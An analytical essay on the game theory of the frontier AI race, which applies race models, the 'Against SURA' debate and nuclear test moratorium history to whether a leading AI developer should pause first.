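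In section 42 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls separates two problems, a distinction he took from the economist Amartya Sen. In the isolation problem, each person decides rationally given what the others do, but the result is worse for everyone than some other course. Rawls calls this the general case of the prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is a binding collective undertaking. In the assurance problem, people are willing to do their share if others do theirs, but they need assurance that the others will. Rawls thinks penalties help here too, because people trust a scheme more when they believe somebody can enforce it.

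If a developer facing the isolation problem asks for a law, the law has to restrain the developer itself, which would otherwise cheat. A developer facing the assurance problem needs only good enough evidence that its rival will slow down too, so reliable verification might achieve much of what a law would.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

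The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so this raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff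 by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), which gives the equilibrium safety level. If that number is 1 or more, the equilibrium is complete safety.

If µ = 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five. So more teams and more enmity both make things worse, which is what one would expect. (There is an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a winner from a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.)

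In this model, the risk of disaster is never higher when nobody knows any team's capability than when teams know their own or everyone's. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, teams that don't know any capabilities take full precautions and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows its own capability, and about 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have a reason to cut corners. At low enmity and low µ, however, it can be safer for everyone to know all capabilities than for each team to know only its own.

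Enmity is a slightly misleading name, because *e* also depends on how bad a disaster would be. It is the loss a team suffers when a rival wins, as a fraction of the loss it would suffer in a disaster. With five teams, µ = 1 and no information, teams take full precautions when *e* is 0.2 or less. This means the drop from a rival's success to a disaster is at least four times the drop from one's own success to a rival's. A developer that says human extinction would be far worse than losing to a competitor is therefore claiming low enmity, and in this version of the model it should take full precautions.

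### Which game are the developers in?

People who want America to win the race usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs of 3 if both sides hold back, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs reflect the belief that artificial general intelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does.

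Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and argue from this that a race would raise the risk of great-power war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. If they are right, winning is worth much less than the racers suppose. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom, and the disagreement is largely about that probability.

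Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out the boundaries between the games. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win and never loses control, so a "pause" in this model is closer to pacing. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a loss of control −*C*.

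With Roussel and colleagues' standard settings, the formulas put two equally capable states in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below about 1.6 and in an assurance game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. So someone who thinks a loss of control would be worse than defeat by ten times as much as defeat is worse than victory should not race at all. If the faster developer is less certain to win, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

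This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. The exact numbers matter less than how widely they vary with assumptions that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that governments' fears may not be growing so steadily.

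People who agree that it is an assurance game can still disagree about *p*. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the coordination a slowdown needs was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. If she is right, a developer could have the preferences Katzke and Futerman describe, and *p* could still be below its threshold.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the answer

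A developer that fears catastrophe more may be no readier to slow down alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect either player's choice, because everyone suffers it no matter who causes it. Both players then race because each fears the other will get there first.

A small example shows what is right about this. Suppose that, to the developer, winning and keeping control is worth 10, a rival's controlled victory is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth −*K*, whoever built the system. If both race, each wins half the time, and the winner loses control with probability *q*. The developer's expected payoff is then *d* = 5(1 − *q*) − *qK*. If the developer slows alone, the rival is certain to win and loses control with the same probability, so the developer's expected payoff is *b* = −*qK*. The loss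 from slowing alone is therefore *d* − *b* = 5(1 − *q*).

*K* has dropped out, as the preemption model implies. But *q* has not. Slowing alone costs 4.5 if the risk is 10%, and only 0.5 if it is 90%, because there is less point in beating a rival to something that neither can control. The cost of catastrophe also still affects the other half of the threshold. If both slow and the risk falls to *r*, then *a* = 5(1 − *r*) − *rK*, while racing alone gives *c* = 10(1 − *q*) − *qK*. The table shows three sets of beliefs:

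| Risk in a race (*q*) | Risk if both slow (*r*) | Cost of losing control (*K*) | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10 | 4.7 | −1 | 8 | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 2.9 | −10 | −1 | −5.5 | Assurance game, slow if *p* > 54% |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | −5.5 | −50 | −45 | −47.5 | Assurance game, slow if *p* > 6% |

The developer in the last row should slow down even if it is 90% sure its rival will race. Public warnings of extinction are hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the first row, so a developer that issues them probably can't use the prisoner's dilemma as an excuse for racing.

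Whether slowing is best still depends on what the rival does, because in this example the rival is just as dangerous whether or not anyone is chasing it. That could change if a rival with nobody close behind would take more care. In the second row, slowing alone becomes better than racing if it reduces the rival's risk from 10% to less than 5.5%. In the third row, a fall from 50% to below 47.5% is enough. Whether a leading developer's restraint would have that effect depends on the actual companies and how far apart they are.

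A higher estimate of risk can also be a reason to keep racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racer gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes. If a racing winner's chance of losing control is 30% instead of 15%, the harm a catastrophe must do before an equal competitor should pause alone rises from about 8.9 to 21, because the extra risk makes the rival much faster. This result makes sense if developers accept the danger to save time, but less sense if the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, however carefully.

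In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose existing AI systems would remain dangerous even if firms stopped racing. A firm that thinks it may soon be wiped out anyway has less of a future to protect, so it has less to lose from a little extra risk. In that situation, a higher level of background risk prolongs the race, and only the prospect of risk growing further deters firms from continuing.

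### More than one round and more than one rival

All the tables so far assume that developers choose once, but they can change their minds every month and respond to each other, which makes the prisoner's dilemma less hopeless. Suppose, with its original numbers, that each developer slows as long as the other does but races forever once the other has raced. A developer that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in the first round, then 2 instead of 4 in every later one. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. Cheating gains it nothing overall if δ is at least 1/3. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, δ must be at least 0.58.

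When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated between two patient developers, it behaves like an assurance game. Both can keep slowing down out of self-interest, without a government to fine them. They can also both keep racing, since neither gains by slowing alone against a rival that always races.

In response to the September calls for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this with a much richer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two profit-maximising firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If the risk is low, racing is the equilibrium. If it is high, pacing can be an equilibrium but permanent racing cannot, and in between, both are possible. As long as the risk stays below a certain ceiling and each firm can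 see what the other does, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when it is at least as profitable for both firms as racing.

Firms that cared only about profit could sustain a slowdown without the government, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier. This is awkward for developers who say they want a slowdown but need the government to get one. But a single firm cannot bring about a slowdown by slowing down if its rival is determined to race. In one of their examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow. Racing from the start gives 0.3448, about 1.5% more.

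The result depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing. If a company keeps its models hidden before release, it can build a lead before anyone reacts, and beyond a certain delay pacing breaks down at intermediate levels of risk. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once, so learning about a rival's strength can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so being able to watch each other protects both.

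In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, transparency can help or hurt. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Quicker news of a rival's stop makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to go first, and at intermediate levels of trust this can destroy an agreement to stop together.

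The threat of punishment deters cheating only if rivals will still be able to punish the cheater. If the first company to reach full recursive self-improvement gained a permanent advantage, its rivals could do nothing to it afterwards, and the last stretch of the race would be much more like a game played once. Fudenberg and Koh's models have no point at which a lead becomes permanent, so they may be too optimistic if the real race has one.

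They also have only two firms. Suppose a developer has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil a slowdown by racing. In the assurance game above, the chance that all four slow has to exceed 2/3, so each must be about 90% likely to slow. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because companies that watch each other may all slow once the first few do. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for permanent stopping extends to any number of firms when everyone can see each stop immediately.

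Real developers also play several games at once. Anthropic competes with OpenAI while America competes with China, and Anthropic's payoffs may be quite different in the two contests. Amodei was confident at Davos that he and Hassabis could work something out if China were not competing, which suggests that he sees the domestic race as an assurance game. If so, competition with China could be a good reason not to halt without being a good reason to go faster than OpenAI.

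The models of the race also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models on a repeated race in which unsafe development is the better choice in every round but builds up a risk that could make the company lose everything it has earned. Only the company that takes this risk bears it, whereas a loss of control would harm everyone. A company that counts only its own losses will take more of that wider risk than the public would want. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a separate part of the pressure to race, alongside impatience and the contest for the prize. So when a developer says that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, we should ask whose payoffs it has used. Racing may be best for its shareholders and bad for everyone else, in which case the payoffs explain why it races but don't justify it.

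Finally, developers are not equally strong, and the leader has a weaker excuse for racing. Suppose that in the model of Roussel and colleagues the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both sides race or both pause. If it pauses while the other races, it still wins about 62% of the time. The leader should pause whatever the other does once *C* is above about 1.4, whereas the laggard should race even against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the laggard can defend racing by pointing to its rival.

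## What would change if one leading developer stopped first?

If the leading developer stopped training more capable models and nobody followed, a rival would eventually catch up and begin setting the frontier itself. If rivals kept working at their old speed, the stop would delay the frontier by only about as long as the leader had been ahead.

A leading developer's head start is usually short. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that one American AI company seldom leads another by more than a few months, and that Chinese models seldom trail American ones by more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had recently held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei writing in October that this had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month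 model lead". With gaps this small, a single new model can change which company is in front.

Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that their models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and adds that most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. The gap is therefore also a rough guide to how soon people anywhere can run a model as capable as today's best American one. It may be somewhat wider than these figures suggest, because Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

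### How much delay would a stop buy?

A stop might also persuade other developers to stop. If the leader is three months ahead and its stop has a 10% chance of triggering a joint pause of 12 months, the expected delay is 3 + 0.10 × 12 = 4.2 months. In general, the expected delay is *L* + *pT*, where *L* is the lead, *p* is the chance of triggering a joint pause and *T* is its length. The table keeps the lead at three months and varies *p* and *T*.

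| Chance of triggering a joint pause | Expected delay if the joint pause lasts 12 months | Expected delay if it lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 3% | 3.4 months | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 4.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 25% | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 50% | 9.0 months | 21.0 months |

Someone who thinks *p* is 3% and someone who thinks it is 50% will disagree about whether stopping is worthwhile, even if they agree about everything else. Nobody has a good way to measure *p*, which should include only the chance that the stop adds. If there was already a 5% chance of a joint pause and the stop raises it to 15%, *p* is 10%.

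The sum slightly overestimates the expected delay because it assumes that the joint pause begins only after the rivals have caught up. If the rivals stopped on the same day as the leader, the joint pause would delay the frontier by a total of 12 months rather than 15, and the expected delay would be 3.9 months.

It also assumes that the rivals' speed doesn't depend on the leader, which is doubtful. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Companies behind the leader can see which methods work and copy some of them. If the rivals move 10% more slowly without a leader to follow, they will reach the point the leader would have reached in a year about 4.7 months late, instead of three. But the rivals might hire the leader's researchers and win its customers. If they move 10% faster, the delay shrinks to about 1.6 months, and if they move 25% faster, it disappears.

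So if one developer stopped, that alone would probably gain a few months. Whether that is a lot depends on what people could do with the time. Amodei called even a six-week delay "substantial" by the standards of AI development.

### Would China take the lead?

In September, Amodei wrote that pacing in democracies is limited by their lead over authoritarian regimes, and that if they slow down by more, unpaced Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The argument is good when applied to a slowdown by the whole American industry, but weaker when applied to a stop by a single company. If the leading American developer stopped while three months ahead of the next American one and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, other American companies would still be ahead, and the American lead would shrink from seven months to about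 four.

Even a slowdown across the whole American industry might shrink the American lead by less than people expect. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. One form of drafting is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies can also wait for training data to become cheaper, adopt methods American companies have already proven, or steal secrets.

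According to the think tank IFP, the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. If that is right, Chinese developers would slow down once they had no leader to learn from. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies delayed each public release by an extra six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that this is a delay in release rather than pacing. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

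These estimates are rough, and evidence about distillation is scarce. American companies are also trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will already have lost much of what they gain from distillation, so a slowdown would take less away from them, but the American lead should also grow.

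The drafting argument is a weak reason for one developer to stop alone. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could still draft behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument is a much better reason for a law that binds every American developer, and ChinaTalk uses it this way to suggest that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

Qian doubts that any lead would be enough to make Americans comfortable. People in Washington said that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down, but when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the worry is less about capabilities than about a general fear of losing, which people then support with selective evidence. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so "every month counts",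 but one could say the same of a two-year lead. If a developer says that it would slow down if not for China, it is reasonable to ask how many months of lead it would need.

### The argument over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, who wrote the satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, came out against unilateral pauses in autumn 2026. His LessWrong essay "Against SURA" criticises a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He says its supporters believe that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it, and that the company's employees, including safety staff, should quit. They also believe, by his account, that a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

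Alexander divides the futures that might go well into two. In Plan A, the world agrees to pause. In Plan C, there is no such agreement, and companies have to make powerful AI safe while competing with one another. He prefers Plan A and wants people to work for it, but he thinks it will probably fail, so a large part of our chance of survival lies in Plan C. Plan C goes better if the people building the most capable models care about alignment. If those people quit, or their company stops, less careful people will build the models instead. So a stop meant to bring about Plan A does harm in the more likely case that Plan A never happens, and Alexander thinks it might even make Plan A less likely.

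We can put this argument into a formula. Let *g* be the chance of a global pause if the developer carries on, and let Δ be the amount that its stop adds to that chance. Let *A* be the chance that things go well with a global pause, *C* the chance that they go well without one, and *h* the amount by which the stop lowers *C*. Stopping is better when

Δ(*A* − *C*) > (1 − *g* − Δ)*h*.

The left side is the benefit of the stop making a global pause more likely, and the right side is the damage the stop does if there is no global pause.

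Suppose *g* is 10%, Δ is 10 percentage points, *A* is 95% and *C* is 75%. The overall chance of disaster if the developer carries on is then 23%, close to the 25% that Alexander gives. Stopping is better only if it lowers *C* by less than 2.5 points, so even slight damage to Plan C would make stopping a mistake. If the stop adds only 3 points to the chance of a global pause, the limit falls to about 0.7 points.

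Now suppose that *C* is only 10%, because aligning powerful AI is very hard without a long pause. Then stopping is better even if it ruins Plan C completely, since Plan C was worth little anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about Plan C. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure than either of them, but he sees several ways Plan C could be almost hopeless. Having AI do the alignment research might not work, or the companies might do it badly even if it could work. People might also solve alignment and then use the resulting AIs in a way that ends in disaster.

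Mowshowitz agrees that we need Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees about *h*. If every careful person left the industry, he accepts, Plan C would suffer. But it is much less obvious what happens when a few more people leave, or when a few more companies hear that they should stop. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help even Plan C, and he thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly do get the public's attention. He also denies Alexander's claim that a consensus has formed in favour of SURA, and says that few people hold the full version. (Mowshowitz thinks, in addition, that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, which is an argument about morality rather than strategy.)

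The appeal to small changes is convincing for a single employee, but less so for a leading developer. If one of a handful of frontier developers stopped, it would greatly change who builds the most capable models. It would also be much bigger news than a resignation. So *h* and Δ should both be larger for a company, and without an estimate of each, we can't tell which grows more.

### A pause that can end

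Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander that a more limited pause avoids the objection. The company would stop training more capable models and move its staff to safety research and products. If no other developer followed, it would resume training them.

Alexander objects that a stop removes careful people from the frontier. Under Irving's proposal, they stay at the company, which keeps selling its existing models and, if the pause is short enough, keeps part of its lead. If the developer that is three months ahead pauses for two months, with a 10% chance of triggering the 12-month joint pause, the expected delay is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 months. That is one month less than if it had stopped for good, but it is still a month ahead if nobody follows.

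Irving's proposal also depends on an estimate of how likely rivals are to follow a pause that they know may end soon. A rival could just wait two months. But a two-month pause is more likely to happen than a permanent one, because a board of directors might agree to the first when it would never agree to the second.

Stopping first looks more attractive if the rival is in an assurance game, because the rival can see that the leader has stopped and no longer has to guess whether it will. With the payoffs from the earlier assurance game, the rival gets 4 for slowing down too and 3 for racing alone, so it slows down. But if racing alone is worth 5 to the rival, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it races.

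The leader may not know whether its rival would follow if it stopped. If it stops for good, it gets 4 if the rival follows and 0 if the rival keeps racing. If it keeps racing, it gets 2 either way. So stopping is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to follow. If the leader can resume, and so gets, say, 1.5 instead of 0 when the rival keeps racing, stopping is better if the chance that the rival will follow is above 20%. With several rivals, they may all have to follow.

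Irving also warned that conditional promises are harder to carry out than they look. Suppose five developers each promise to stop once the other four have stopped. All five could keep that promise forever without anyone stopping. To avoid this, they would need a common date or one developer willing to stop first. They would also need to agree on what counts as stopping, because any given date could favor a company that had just finished training a model over one that was halfway through.

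Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recommends a similar sequence of steps aimed at an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

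Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, the three months in the delay calculation hardly matter, and nearly all the value of going first comes from the chance of an agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. On that view, even a few months would be valuable without an agreement.

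Some opponents of an early pause object to the timing, because a developer can use its lead only once. If a month of safety work will be worth three times as much just before AI systems can build their own successors, then a developer that uses up a three-month lead today gives up the equivalent of nine months of today's work. The same concern applies to countries, since a smaller lead leaves less room to slow down at the critical moment. But the objection assumes that the developer will recognise that moment and then stop. A company that has never stopped before may find it hard to do so when its fastest progress and largest profits are just ahead.

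Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has long doubted that AI has to be an arms race. In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", she argued that people who worry about AI too readily dismiss slowing it down as impossible. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, and that scientists sometimes do it themselves. In 1974, for example, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and researchers held off until they had agreed on safety rules. If Grace is right, people who put *p* at 2% or 3% may be relying more on a habit of thought than on evidence about rivals. But no trillion-dollar companies were competing to do the biologists' experiments first, so the example shows that such restraint is possible, but not how likely it is in AI.

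### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

A pause might also make later progress more sudden. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a realistic pause would stop companies from training larger models but not stop the world from making more and better chips. Once the pause ended, companies could use all the new chips at once. Capabilities would then jump, leaving researchers less time to learn from intermediate models.

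Suppose that after a 12-month joint pause, companies make the next 12 months' worth of progress in six. Powerful AI then arrives six months late instead of 12. In the delay sum, the expected delay falls from 4.2 months to 3.6. The loss of time to study the models may matter more, because safety researchers have half as long to find out what goes wrong at each intermediate level of capability.

Belrose also thought that alignment research would stall during a pause, because it depends on experiments with capable models. She blamed the field's poor results before 2020 on the lack of such models. Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, and Amodei accepts it for the models of 2023 but not for those of 2026. A company that moved its staff to safety research, as Irving suggests, could study its own strongest models.

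The catch-up objection is also weaker against one developer's stop than against a global pause. If only the leader stops, its rivals keep training, so no sudden jump builds up at the frontier. The jump would happen at the company that paused, which might restart with more chips, methods copied from its rivals and a strong wish to regain first place. It could reduce this danger by announcing, before it stopped, a limit on the size of its first training run after the pause.

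Critics replied to Belrose that nobody wanted to lift all limits at once, and that a pause was meant to buy time for international regulation. She answered that they could not just assume the regulation would follow, which is a fair point about *p*. Belrose stresses two separate objections. She thinks a global pause that achieves its goals is unlikely, and that even if we could impose one, enforcing it would create too much risk of permanent tyranny. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at very roughly 30–40%. With those numbers, a stop that triggers a global pause is worse than a stop that achieves nothing. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 25% will judge the same pause very differently.

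### What happened when others went first

In the nuclear age, both scientists and governments tried going first, with mixed results.

The earliest attempt at restraint was to withhold research results. In January 1939, German chemists reported evidence that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists keep certain results secret. The most important was whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi, and the American groups asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

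Joliot-Curie's team refused to join. In April it published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, more than enough for a chain reaction. The Americans then published their results too. Within days, German physicists had alerted the authorities in Berlin to the possibilities of nuclear energy.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and important papers on plutonium did not appear until 1946. Fermi's group also withheld its finding that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be suitable for a reactor. A German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that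 Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard's plan to withhold research results failed in 1939 because one equally advanced team was enough to undo it. A leading AI developer with several close rivals would face a similar problem if it stopped first. Withholding results became easier by the summer of 1940, when much of Europe was at war, France had fallen, and a few editors could control what was published. Still, the physicists continued their research and only kept the results from Germany. That kind of secrecy is much easier to combine with trying to win a race than a pause is.

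The Soviet Union's 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests was closer to a pause. On 31 March it announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to start again if the West kept testing. The timing was convenient, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and the British went ahead with their tests that spring and summer.

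In August, Western and Soviet-bloc experts meeting in Geneva agreed on how a system for detecting secret tests might work. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were due to begin, if the Soviet Union also refrained. By that date the Soviet Union had given up its own moratorium, and it tested until early November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

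Others did join, but only after seven months, when the Soviet Union had already resumed testing. By then they had completed their own tests, and they had some prospect of verification and a public frightened of radioactive fallout. The Soviet announcement probably added to the pressure on Eisenhower, but it is hard to say how much it achieved by itself.

The end of that moratorium supports Belrose's worry about catching up. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. It had clearly prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed testing within weeks. But two years later the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, so the burst of testing didn't prevent a lasting agreement.

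Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in 1985. He stopped Soviet tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, said that a ban could not be properly verified, and wanted to keep testing its own weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

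Developers fear this outcome, in which the leader or an equal stops for 18 months while its main rival carries on. The Soviet Union could still deter an attack, because it already had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but a company with a three-month lead would be far behind after stopping for that long. Gorbachev's pause did weaken the claim that nobody could verify a ban, because in 1986 Soviet scientists let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near their main test site. Stopping first can therefore help make a later agreement possible, even if the rival doesn't stop.

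The psychologist Charles Osgood set out a theory of how to go first in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", usually shortened to GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance and invites the other to respond in kind. It then carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. The other side must be able to check the step, and the step must not leave the first side unable to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it tries to take advantage, the first side resists firmly, then goes back to offering small steps.

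The usual example is President Kennedy's announcement on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the two sides agreed on a hotline and signed the partial test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported a theory like Osgood's. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments the previous autumn, and they had been discussing a test ban for years. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev also had other reasons to make cuts, since the Soviet Union was collapsing and he worried about who would control its weapons.

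Osgood's rules fit Irving's limited pause quite well. Under them, the leader would start with a pause shorter than its lead, set the dates in advance, and tell rivals exactly what they would have to do in return. The leader could then find out whether anyone would follow, without risking its whole position. Something like this happened on a very small scale in September 2026, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its next model, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence about whether it would match a pause.

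A pause is also harder for rivals to see. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see when training began. Osgood would consider this a serious defect even if Anthropic was telling the truth, because a rival can hardly be expected to respond to a step it cannot check.

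## Does a place at the frontier reduce risk by more than it speeds up the race?

If one developer's stop would delay AI by only a few months, leaving the race achieves little, but that doesn't show that staying in it does any good. Anthropic argues that it does. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the company's founders believed a careful developer could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with the risk if the company did not exist. But a developer that builds more capable models also makes dangerous ones arrive sooner, so whatever good it does has to outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

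People who defend staying at the frontier say that rivals copy a leader's safety practices, that safety research needs the most capable models, that governments listen to a leading company, and that a careful developer should build powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

### Will rivals copy a leader's safety practices?

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that competition pushes other companies to be careful too. They can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to hire the best people. He says the strategy is not to rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

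His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he tells them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

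This is plausible, because companies compete hard for the few people who can do frontier research. But Amodei does not say what X was or which company changed, so outsiders cannot check the story. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise X whether or not it influenced them, which would mislead other companies about how much X matters.

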